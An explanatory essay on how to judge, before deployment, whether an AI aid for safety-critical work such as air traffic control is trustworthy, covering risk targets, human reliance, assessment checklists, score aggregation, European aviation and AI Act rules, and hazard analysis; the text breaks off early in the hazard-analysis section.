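# Judging the trustworthiness of AI for safety-critical systems before deployment: what analysis can establish without empirical testing

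## What an assessment before deployment has to show

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, railway signals, a ship's steering and the shutdown system of a nuclear power plant. Nobody can make such systems free of all danger. Engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI. Before deployment, someone therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable and then show that the system stays below that level.

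An ex ante assessment takes place before a system is deployed. It can include empirical tests, such as running a prototype in a simulator or watching people work with it. These tests are empirical because they produce observations whose outcome the assessor's assumptions did not fix in advance. The rest of the assessment is conceptual, which means the assessor reasons from definitions, design documents, models and existing knowledge without collecting new observations of the system in use.

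### Why assess on paper at all

Timing and the rarity of some failures limit what testing can show about a system's safety. Developers make the choices that matter most for safety, such as whether an AI system acts by itself or only gives advice, before there is anything to test. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, warn that developers who put off dealing with certification requirements risk costly redesigns and missed hazards, or even the failure of the whole project. Even once a system can be tested, a failure that should happen less than once in a million uses will almost never turn up in a trial of a few hundred.

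Some tests would also be dangerous. For example, assessors may not steer two full airliners towards each other to see whether a controller notices. A simulator removes the danger, but the assessor then has to ask whether people behave in it as they do at work. Often the system does not exist yet. In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that no AI system with a medium level of automation was yet active in aviation operations. They tried out their assessment method on a prototype that helps controllers sequence aircraft, and accepted that the insights would remain qualitative.

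### An aid that proposes clearances

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart by issuing clearances, such as instructions to change heading or flight level. In the airspace considered here, any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose a controller uses an AI system, the clearance aid, that follows the same traffic and proposes clearances. The controller accepts, amends or rejects each proposal before it can reach a pilot.

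The aid is invented, but researchers are building similar ones. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that may one day help controllers by proposing clearances. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing them. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further with a digital controller that takes over some tasks itself. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations, a human and the digital controller together managed up to 25 percent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector.

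AI is already used in live air traffic management, but for a different task. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a planning tool called SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*) and had expanded it nationwide by 11 November (Broderick, 2026, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*). SMART forecasts congestion hours or days ahead, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. Controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to the agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*.

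The numbers for the clearance aid are illustrative. Nobody has measured them on a real system. The aid makes one unsafe proposal in 1,000. The target is at most one accepted unsafe clearance per million proposals. A million proposals will then contain about 1,000 unsafe ones, and the controller may let one of these through and has to stop the other 999. Write *u* for the share of proposals that are unsafe and *m* for the share of unsafe proposals that the controller misses. The target requires

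*u* × *m* ≤ 1/1,000,000

and with *u* at 1/1,000, *m* can be no higher than 1/1,000.

Without the controller, the aid would exceed the target a thousandfold. The controller can therefore miss no more than one unsafe proposal in 1,000, so the safety claim depends on human performance. If a better aid made one unsafe proposal in 10,000, the controller could miss one unsafe proposal in 100 but would still have to catch the rest.

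The multiplication is correct only if *m* describes the unsafe proposals that the aid actually makes. If most of these look sensible on the screen, controllers will miss a larger share of them than they would of glaring errors, and an assessor who took *m* from glaring errors would underestimate the risk.

### Trustworthiness and trust

A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify relying on it, while trust is the attitude of the person who relies on it. The literature separates the two less clearly. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, point out that "trustworthiness" is used both for an objective attribute of a system and for someone's perception of it. Only the objective sense is useful for a safety assessment, because an air traffic controller's good opinion of an aid does not make the aid safe.

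People can trust a system less or more than it deserves. Air traffic controllers who watched two Bluebird agents in a simulator often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not win controllers' trust if it does not control traffic the way a professional would. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that if nobody understands a perfectly safe system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it wholesale.

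The safety of the clearance aid depends on reliance, which is behaviour, rather than on either of these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A controller with a crowded sector and no time to think could be in this position. The aim is appropriate reliance, where the controller accepts the aid's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. A controller who rejected every proposal would meet the safety target but get no benefit from the aid.

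How often people follow a system's advice does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose two controllers each receive 1,000 proposals, one of which is unsafe, and each accepts 999. One controller rejects the unsafe proposal, while the other rejects a safe one and accepts the unsafe one.

An assessment must also show that people's trust in the system is warranted, which researchers on automation define as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the usual way to check this is to vary how trustworthy the system is and measure whether people's reliance changes with it. Studying the system more closely cannot replace this experiment, because the experiment measures how people respond to a difference in the system.

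Some evidence suggests that controllers are good at catching a tool's wrong outputs. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed work in two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers. They found that controllers learn from experience and from colleagues when a tool needs checking in unusual cases, and that they compare one tool with another when in doubt. Controllers are also trained never to rely on tools alone. But these are familiar tools, which detect possible conflicts between aircraft and leave the solution to the controller. No controller has such experience with a new aid on its first day, and the study does not measure how many wrong outputs controllers miss.

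This also means that nobody can judge trustworthiness from the software alone. Stroeve and colleagues argue that safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI system, because its effect on safety depends on other systems, people, procedures and current conditions. The same clearance aid meets the target with a controller who stops 999 of every 1,000 unsafe proposals, but misses it by a factor of 100 with one who stops 900. An assessor therefore has to judge the aid for a particular use and within the stated range of conditions its makers designed it for. In aviation and road transport, this range is called the operational design domain.

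### Claims about the design, about a model and about the world

Assessors make claims of quite different kinds, and the wording often hides the difference.

Some claims are about the design, such as "the aid has a stop function" or "no clearance goes out until the controller has accepted it." To check them, an assessor reads the design documents and traces every path by which a proposal could reach a pilot. If the documents are complete, this settles whether the design has these properties, but not whether the stop function was built correctly or whether a controller will use it in time.

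Other claims are about a model of the system. One such claim is that the aid never proposes a clearance that leads to a loss of separation between any two aircraft within a given range of positions and speeds. An analyst may be able to prove this mathematically for every case in the range, which no amount of testing could do. The proof needs an environment model, a description of the world outside the aid, which includes assumptions about the wind, how tightly aircraft turn and how soon pilots act on an instruction. The proof rules out a loss of separation only if these assumptions hold.

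Suppose an analyst proves that aircraft will stay safely separated if pilots begin a turn within 15 seconds, but one pilot takes 35. At 450 knots, the extra 20 seconds carry the aircraft 2.5 nautical miles further on its old heading than the analyst allowed for, which is half the required horizontal separation. The proof contains no error, but it does not apply to this aircraft because the pilot did not meet its condition.

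Other claims are about the world, such as "controllers who use the aid will miss at most one unsafe proposal in 1,000". From analysis alone, an assessor can only predict whether this is true. The prediction may be good if it draws on many studies of similar people doing similar work, and the more similar they are, the more confidence it deserves. It can still turn out false even if the reasoning contains no mistake, because the behaviour it describes has not happened yet.

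A larger model cannot replace claims about the world, because adding the controller to it only moves the uncertainty from the conclusion to the premises. The calculation with *u* and *m* does include the controller, with a miss rate of one in 1,000, and validly proves that the whole arrangement meets the target. But it assumes that *m* is no higher than 1/1,000, which is a claim about the world. The figure of one unsafe proposal in 1,000 for *u* is also such a claim, because it depends on the traffic that the aid will actually meet.

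The most likely mistake in practice is to establish one kind of claim and treat it as another. This can easily happen with human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An assessor may need only an afternoon with the documents to confirm that the design lets the controller reject every proposal, but the safety target requires that the controller actually reject the unsafe ones.

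### Verification and validation

Engineers have an older pair of terms, verification and validation, that cuts across these distinctions. Both start from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the intended use. Teaching slides from UC Irvine phrase the two questions as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

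The usage is not uniform. The same slides take their formal definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, in which validation means checking the software against its requirements at the end of development. On that definition a faulty requirement could pass unnoticed. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, avoid the problem by asking both questions twice, about the requirements and about the product. For the clearance aid this gives four tasks:

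| | The requirements | The finished aid |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are they correct and complete as written? | Is there objective evidence that the aid satisfies them? |
| Validation | Do they express what safe control of traffic needs? | Does it serve that need when representative controllers use it in representative traffic? |

Both tasks in the requirements column consist largely of reviewing documents. NASA likewise describes validation as evaluating documents and other products of development to make sure that they define the right behaviour. Proofs as well as tests can provide evidence that the aid satisfies its requirements, but validating the finished aid requires controllers and traffic.

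A trial in Project Bluebird shows how a system can satisfy a plausible specification that is wrong for its use. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bluebird's agents were put through simulated exercises from the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS and graded by the course's instructors. In August 2025 a rule-based agent called Hawk went through three half-hour exercises. It kept the aircraft separated throughout, so it would have met a specification that said only "5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet at all times". But the assessor graded its safety "Unsatisfactory", noting one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation. Trainees learn to issue clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the wind does and however slowly the pilot responds, and Hawk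 did not always do so.

Ninety minutes of simulated traffic is a small sample, and such grades depend on expert judgement. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 other runs by trainees and agents. Their agreement was 0.64, far above chance but below the 1 that would mean complete agreement. Hawk also controlled the traffic alone, so the trial did not measure how many of its bad clearances a controller would have stopped.

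Still, only part of the finding required testing. An assessor could have read the NATS course material and written its stricter standard into the specification. Finding the seven occasions on which Hawk fell short of that standard required running the exercises with an instructor watching.

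## The criteria of trustworthiness and what checking a design against them shows

An assessor who writes a specification for the clearance aid, or judges the makers' own, has to decide which properties matter. Public bodies have drawn up several lists of properties, and the lists agree on most of the headings. But a heading such as "transparency" can refer to a line in a design document, a quantity measured on the system, or an effect on the controller. The assessor will learn different things from a list depending on which of these they check.

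### The lists in use

The European list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission appointed. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines name seven requirements: transparency; accountability; human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; technical robustness and safety; societal and environmental well-being; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The group then turned them into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot of an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. The questionnaire divides each requirement into topics, so technical robustness and safety, for instance, covers resistance to attack, general safety, accuracy, and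 reliability with fallback plans. The organisation that develops or uses the system answers the questions itself.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. That suits the clearance aid, since a good explanation does not make a bad clearance acceptable. Human oversight and effects on society and the environment are both requirements in ALTAI, but the NIST list has no separate entry for either.

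*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) follows a draft ISO standard in defining trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The phrase "in a verifiable way" matters most to an assessor, because it excludes any property that nobody can check. The definition does not specify whose expectations count when controllers, airlines and passengers want different things.

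The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) organises its guidance by the kinds of work to be done rather than by the qualities a system should have. As Stroeve and colleagues summarise it, the guidance has four building blocks. Trustworthiness analysis establishes what the system is for and what risks it brings, including ethical ones. AI assurance provides the evidence that the developers built the system properly. Human factors covers how people work with it. Safety risk mitigation adds safeguards where the developers cannot fully explain how the model reaches its results.

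AI assurance needs its own block because the usual method for aviation software does not work for neural networks. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, and each line back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a neural network cannot be traced this way because its behaviour comes from training and the resulting weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on cases outside its training data.

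More recently, EASA (2026) arranged the same material under four themes in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities: AI assurance, including data management; transparency and explainability; human oversight and human factors; and ethics and societal acceptance. The agency advises authorities to consider these together, not as separate checklists, and says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

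### Which evidence could settle each criterion

For each of the seven European requirements, the table gives an example of a question about the clearance aid that each kind of evidence could settle.

| Requirement | Design document | Measurement on the aid | Experiment with controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can the controller reject every proposal? | How much time does a proposal leave for a decision? | How many unsafe proposals do controllers miss? |
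| Technical robustness and safety | Is there a fallback if radar data stop? | How often is a proposal unsafe? | Do controllers keep traffic apart when the aid suddenly fails? |
| Privacy and data governance | Who may see the records of a controller's decisions? | Can someone identify a controller from the stored data? | Seldom needed |
| Transparency | Which reasons should the display show? | Do the displayed reasons match what produced the proposal? | Do the reasons help controllers notice a bad proposal? |
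| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Which airlines and aircraft types do the training data include? | Does the aid delay some airlines more than others without cause? | Can colour-blind controllers read the display? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Does the specification contain a limit on extra fuel? | How much extra fuel do the proposed routes burn? | Do controllers lose skill after months with the aid? |
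| Accountability | Must the aid record each proposal and decision? | Can an investigator reconstruct an incident from the records? | Do controllers know which decisions they answer for? |

The design documents don't contain either of the figures that the safety target depends on. The aid's rate of unsafe proposals, *u*, must be measured in realistic traffic, and the controllers' miss rate, *m*, must be measured in an experiment. An assessor who answered only the questions about design documents could give the aid a good mark on all seven requirements without knowing either figure.

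Some criteria that appear to need only documentation also require a great deal of measurement. For example, a page may be enough to state the operating conditions, but *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA's guidance also requires evidence that verification has left no gaps within them. EASA suggests, as one approach, dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking whether each box has enough data and whether the model behaves stably there.

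The number of boxes grows very fast with the number of variables. A simple description of a pair of aircraft takes six numbers: their distance along two horizontal axes, their difference in height, the speed of each, and the angle between their headings. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals gives a million boxes. A third aircraft adds five more numbers and brings the total to 100 billion, not counting wind. No developer will collect data for every box, so the developer has to argue that most of them never occur or that neighbouring boxes behave alike. An assessor who sees only a tick beside "operating conditions covered" cannot tell how good that argument is.

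### From questions to requirements: the digital controller

ALTAI consists of questions, which must be turned into requirements before engineers can build a system to meet them. Stefani, Deligiannaki and colleagues (2023) worked out a way to do this in *Applying the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, using a digital controller at an early stage of development at DLR as their case. They filtered a large number of questions from many points of view, set priorities, sorted the questions into groups and derived high-level requirements from the result. The examples that follow use the clearance aid to illustrate each step; they are invented and do not come from the DLR project.

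Filtering removes questions that do not apply. For example, ALTAI includes a question on whether the system simulates social interaction, which matters for a chatbot but hardly for a display of headings and flight levels. Even this step takes judgement, because an assessor might drop the questions on personal data, thinking that the aid deals only with aircraft, and forget that it records how often each controller rejects its advice.

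The next step is to rank the questions by priority. Those about fallback plans and over-reliance, where a poor answer can lead to a collision, come before those about energy use. Questions that concern the same part of the design are then grouped together. ALTAI has a question about stopping the system in its section on human oversight and questions about fallback plans in its section on technical robustness. For the aid, they all concern the change from assisted to unassisted control, and the same engineer can deal with them.

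Finally, the assessor derives requirements. The question about fallback plans might yield the requirement that if no radar update arrives for 12 seconds, the aid withdraws its proposals and warns the controller. Anyone can test this by cutting off the data and timing the response. Another ALTAI question is whether the system could de-skill the workforce. A requirement that the aid must not de-skill controllers can't be tested until someone decides which skill is at stake, how to measure it, after how many months, and how much loss is acceptable. A testable version might be that after six months with the aid, controllers handle a set of simulated traffic without it as safely as they did before.

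Stefani and colleagues found the same contrast in their project. Technical questions often led to specific requirements that the developers could readily apply, but ethical questions did so less often. The team emphasised this difficulty because it considered the ethical aspects very important, and it suggested changes for future versions of ALTAI. These findings come from one team working on one system, and the team itself judged which requirements were specific enough.

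The finding may mean that ethical concerns are inherently hard to state precisely, or that engineers have had decades of practice in specifying fallback modes and very little in specifying the loss of skill. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, lean towards the second explanation. They point out that developers had similar trouble with Europe's data protection law, partly because developers could not relate its norms to technical choices. They propose a common vocabulary that links what each part of a system does to the requirements it helps or harms. They also note that ALTAI's own glossary leaves room for interpretation. The de-skilling example gives their view some support, because it became testable once someone had made the missing decisions.

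Either way, requirements that are easy to state tend to get into the specification, and the rest tend to stay in a report. For the clearance aid, omitting a requirement on de-skilling would be a safety problem, because a controller who has lost practice may miss more unsafe proposals, and *m* would rise over the years while the aid stayed the same. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists de-skilling among the agency's ethics objectives and over-reliance under human factors, though both affect *m*.

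### What a "yes" is evidence of

If the makers of the aid answer "yes" when asked whether they have taken measures against over-reliance, they may mean that the training course has a slide about it, that the display prompts for confirmation before a clearance goes out, or that they ran a trial in which controllers caught nearly all of the unsafe proposals. The form records the same answer in each case. A "yes" is at least evidence that somebody has thought about the problem and is willing to put an answer on record.

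The value of a "yes" as evidence depends on how often an inadequate design would also get one. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all designs deal with over-reliance adequately. The makers of 90 percent of the adequate designs answer "yes", but so do the makers of 80 percent of the inadequate ones, because they believe their slide is enough. A "yes" then raises the probability that a design is adequate from 50 percent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent. If an independent reviewer inspected the evidence and passed 90 percent of the adequate designs but only 10 percent of the inadequate ones, a "yes" would raise the probability to 90 percent.

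Having many such answers helps less than one might expect. If the same hopeful developer answers 60 questions, one mistaken belief about how controllers behave can make a dozen answers wrong.

Every neural network meets one criterion used in aviation, full structural coverage. Structural coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests have exercised, and in conventional software, low coverage shows that tests have missed parts of the code. But almost any input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage. Full coverage therefore does not help an assessor tell a good network from a useless one.

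Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, regard self-assessment as inherently subjective. They warn that a field with many frameworks and few practical methods invites "ethicswashing", where an organisation displays a commitment to ethics but changes nothing. An organisation that wants to sell its system also has a reason to interpret each self-assessment question in its own favour.

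Checklists can be defended on the ground that their main use is to find gaps in a design, not to give a verdict on it. In the invented figures above, a "no" lowers the probability of an adequate design from 50 to 33 percent, a much larger change than a "yes" produces. Developers have little reason to invent a failing, so a gap they admit is usually real. If they find it while the design is still on paper, they can fix it with little rework. The DLR team used ALTAI this way, to derive requirements for a system in early development.

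A checklist can also bring in people whom a software project would otherwise leave out. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), a team with specialists in economics, ethics, automotive engineering and software testing applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system called SMIRK. Two members drafted the assessment, two more helped them revise it from an ethical perspective, and four others then examined it from an industrial one. Neither this study nor the DLR one had a comparison project without a checklist, so the claim that ALTAI leads to better requirements rests on plausible reports from people who used it. That claim is modest and would do little harm if wrong, unlike the claim that a completed ALTAI form proves a system is safe.

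### Whether assessors reach the same verdict

If a verdict reflects the design, two competent assessors working independently should reach roughly the same one. Researchers do not appear to have tested this for ALTAI. The SMIRK study cannot show whether assessors would agree, because its groups worked one after another on a shared assessment.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) gives some idea of how closely assessors agree, though on a narrower list. Two assessors scored security controls from 0 to 3, using frozen copies of the material so that both saw the same evidence. They gave identical scores to 18 of 30 items and differed by one level on 11 of the other 12. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.58 when the penalty for a disagreement grew in proportion to its size. It was 0.73 when the penalty grew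 with the square of the size, which gives small disagreements less weight relative to large ones.

That is respectable agreement for a four-level scale, although a one-level difference can turn a pass into a fail if the threshold lies between the two scores. The assessors disagreed mostly on items for which the project had a written description but nothing separate to inspect. For example, a document might describe vulnerability scanning when nothing in the software forced the scan to happen, so one assessor could give credit for the stated intention while the other looked for a mechanism. The study settled such cases by giving the lower score.

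That agreement was between two assessors on 30 items, all about security. ALTAI's questions are broader, and a written description is often the only evidence for an answer, so agreement on them is probably lower. *Ethical AI Governance* (2024), a review of evaluation methods, found inconsistent criteria and metrics even where similar industries used similar methods. It also found that fairness, for which researchers have settled on several metrics, already has fully automated evaluations. Methods that try to cover several aspects of trustworthiness at once are mostly manual or still only concepts.

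### Merging the criteria into one score

Seven separate verdicts make it hard to choose between two designs. Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners, proposes combining the verdicts using multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options that are better in some respects and worse in others. Mattioli and colleagues, who describe the approach, concede that trustworthiness is not strictly measurable, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with. They claim that assessors can still place each attribute on some scale and then combine the results.

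The method begins with a tree. Its root is overall trustworthiness, its main branches are technology, interaction, ethics and intermediaries such as certification bodies, and its leaves are single attributes. Some attributes fit on more than one branch. Explainability belongs to both ethics and interaction, and the programme made what its members call an arbitrary choice. The assessor then picks a metric for each leaf and converts it to a score between 0, where the property is wholly absent, and 1, where the design satisfies the criterion completely. A function *F* combines the scores into a total:

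*S* = *F*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

*F* has to give 0 when all scores are 0 and 1 when all are 1, and it must never fall when a score rises. The usual choice is a weighted sum,

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

with weights that add up to 1. Here are two invented designs for the clearance aid, with only two criteria:

| | Accuracy | Explainability | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
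|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Design B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Design A scores higher if accuracy has a weight of 0.7, and Design B scores higher if the weights are equal. The ranking reverses at an accuracy weight of 0.6, with no change to either design. An assessor who reports only "0.78 against 0.73" presents a fact about the designs and a preference about the criteria as a single finding.

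The conversion to a common scale can matter just as much, and it is easier to overlook. Suppose one aid makes an unsafe proposal once in 1,000 times and another once in 10,000. If the score is the share of safe proposals, the two aids get 0.999 and 0.9999. With equal weights, an advantage of 0.001 in explainability then outweighs a tenfold difference in safety. If the score instead rises by the same amount with each tenfold reduction in unsafe proposals, from 0 when every proposal is unsafe to 1 at one in a million, the aids get 0.50 and 0.67. Explainability would then need an advantage of about 0.17 to make up the difference. Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH, a formal procedure for constructing these scales from stakeholders' preferences. It makes the choice of scale explicit, but the choice still depends on those preferences.

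A weighted sum also lets a strength pay for a weakness. A third design with an accuracy of 0.4 and perfect explainability would get 0.70 with equal weights, exactly as much as Design A. And the sum treats the criteria as independent, which Mattioli and colleagues call a major limitation. They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of criteria as well as to single ones. With two criteria, it takes the lower score and adds the gap between the scores, multiplied by the weight of the stronger criterion on its own. Suppose neither accuracy nor explainability is worth much without the other, so that accuracy alone has a weight of 0.3 and explainability alone 0.2. Then:

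Design A: 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62

Design B: 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72

The third design drops to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which seems closer to what an assessor would want. But this method requires more judgements, because it needs a weight for every combination of criteria short of the full set. Two criteria need two weights, and seven need 126. In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues described this step as work in progress.

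Weighting has a more basic problem for the clearance aid. The safety target is a limit on *u* × *m*, and a design that exceeds it fails however pleasant its display is. Better explanations improve safety only if they help controllers catch unsafe proposals, which lowers *m* and is therefore already counted in the product. Whether they have this effect needs to be tested in experiments with controllers, and an assessor who chooses a weight instead is guessing the result.

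Papademas and colleagues try to reduce the subjectivity by arranging ALTAI's requirements and their components as a network and scoring them with PageRank and TrustRank, two algorithms that rank web pages by the links between them. The calculation is the same whoever runs it, but someone must first decide what the network contains and which parts to connect. Much of the judgement therefore moves to that earlier step.

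A single index can also include properties that do not matter for the intended use. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a vendor that offers two face-recognition systems for airport border control. The vendor charges more for one because it scores higher on an index of "operational adequacy", which rewards speed. The authorities see no benefit in the higher score, because the two systems are equally accurate and the passengers are queuing anyway.

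Stroeve and colleagues rate ten areas separately instead of combining them into a single total: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. Each area is rated acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. Gains in other areas may justify accepting a tolerable rating, whereas an unacceptable rating means that performance is insufficient. Assessors can still disagree about the boundaries between ratings, but decision-makers can see a failure in safety because it is not averaged with the other results.

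### The rules as they stand

Aviation law and the EU AI Act are the two sets of European rules relevant to an aid of this kind. As of December 2026, neither yet provides finished, detailed requirements for it.

EASA first classifies a system by how much it leaves to people. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user. At Level 1, it assists people, who still make the decisions. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The clearance aid belongs to Level 1B, which Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes as cognitive assistance in decision-making. If the aid sent its clearances to pilots itself and the controller could only stop them, it would move to Level 2.

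How much evidence EASA wants depends on this level and on criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers grade the criticality of onboard equipment from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA accepted no machine-learning components at levels A or B, and at the other levels it accepted only models trained offline on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers could not claim a lower level for a component merely because it was a small part of a larger system.

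A wrong clearance can make two airliners collide, so the aid looks highly critical. Its makers will reply that a controller checks every proposal and ask for a lower criticality grade. The same argument helped a system in the United States, where the FAA prefers to settle the criteria case by case with applicants. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and it counted as level D because the pilot always decides. For the clearance aid, the strength of this argument depends on the figure for *m*. If the classification assumes that controllers catch nearly all unsafe proposals, the assessment will require less evidence because of a claim that nobody has tested.

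EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data. The agency told Halldale that the proposal deliberately limits the criticality of AI systems at first and rules out learning during operation. Developers may update a model only offline and through a controlled, documented process. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. It intends to amend several regulations, including those on air traffic management and controllers' licences. The agency's September 2026 summary of its work does not list the second notice, although Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More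 AI in the Cockpit*, reported that month that EASA was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

On 3 June 2026 the agency also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which is guidance, not law. It extends the framework to Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. EASA took comments until 12 August. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports a change to the treatment of criticality that could let a system qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never where its failure could be catastrophic. The applicant for an aid that prevents some conflicts and causes others would then have much to gain from the assessor's estimate of the net effect.

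EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE are writing an industry standard that should eventually specify how to meet such requirements. The standard was still a draft in early October 2026, with publication due on 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems resemble the lists of criteria. They cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They were to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products from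 2 August 2028. The main reason for the first delay was that the technical standards were not ready, which left companies without an agreed way to show that they met the criteria.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or improves efficiency. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems whose malfunction would endanger health and safety remain covered, so the clearance aid could hardly qualify for the exemption, even though it only assists users. In air traffic management, however, the high-risk requirements apply indirectly. The Act amends European aviation law so that rules for this field must take those requirements into account, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards doing so. The date of EASA's final rules therefore matters most to the makers of the aid.

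Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment before they put a system on the market and another after any "substantial modification". Ferrario shows how hard it can be to tell when a modification is substantial. In his example, a company retrains a hospital's triage system every night during an epidemic, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy holds steady, and the company insists it is still the same system, while many of the doctors want a new assessment. Under EASA's proposed ban on learning during operation, this dispute would not arise every night for the clearance aid, but an assessor would still have to decide which of the old answers apply to each new release.

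## Finding hazards by analysis

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes, whereas the lists of criteria start from properties that a good system should have. European railways already use hazard analysis when they make a change that affects safety. Ladj and Boussif (2025), in *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, explain that this produces safety measures and requirements, each assigned to a function, a system or an operating rule. The railway must then demonstrate that the system complies with them. Ladj and Boussif want to extend the process to AI by widening the definition of a hazard.

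### Working through the clearance aid

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that the engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004. It is based on the idea that accidents can happen when no part has failed, because parts that each work as designed can interact unsafely. The analyst therefore treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to keep the aircraft apart, and the analyst looks for ways that control could go wrong. The four steps below follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), but their application to the clearance aid is invented.

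The analyst begins with losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the aid, these are deaths and injuries, damage to aircraft, and delayed flights. Next come the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The aid has at least three:

- Two aircraft are closer together than the required separation.
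- An aircraft is too close to the ground or inside closed airspace.
- A sector holds more aircraft than its controller can keep apart.

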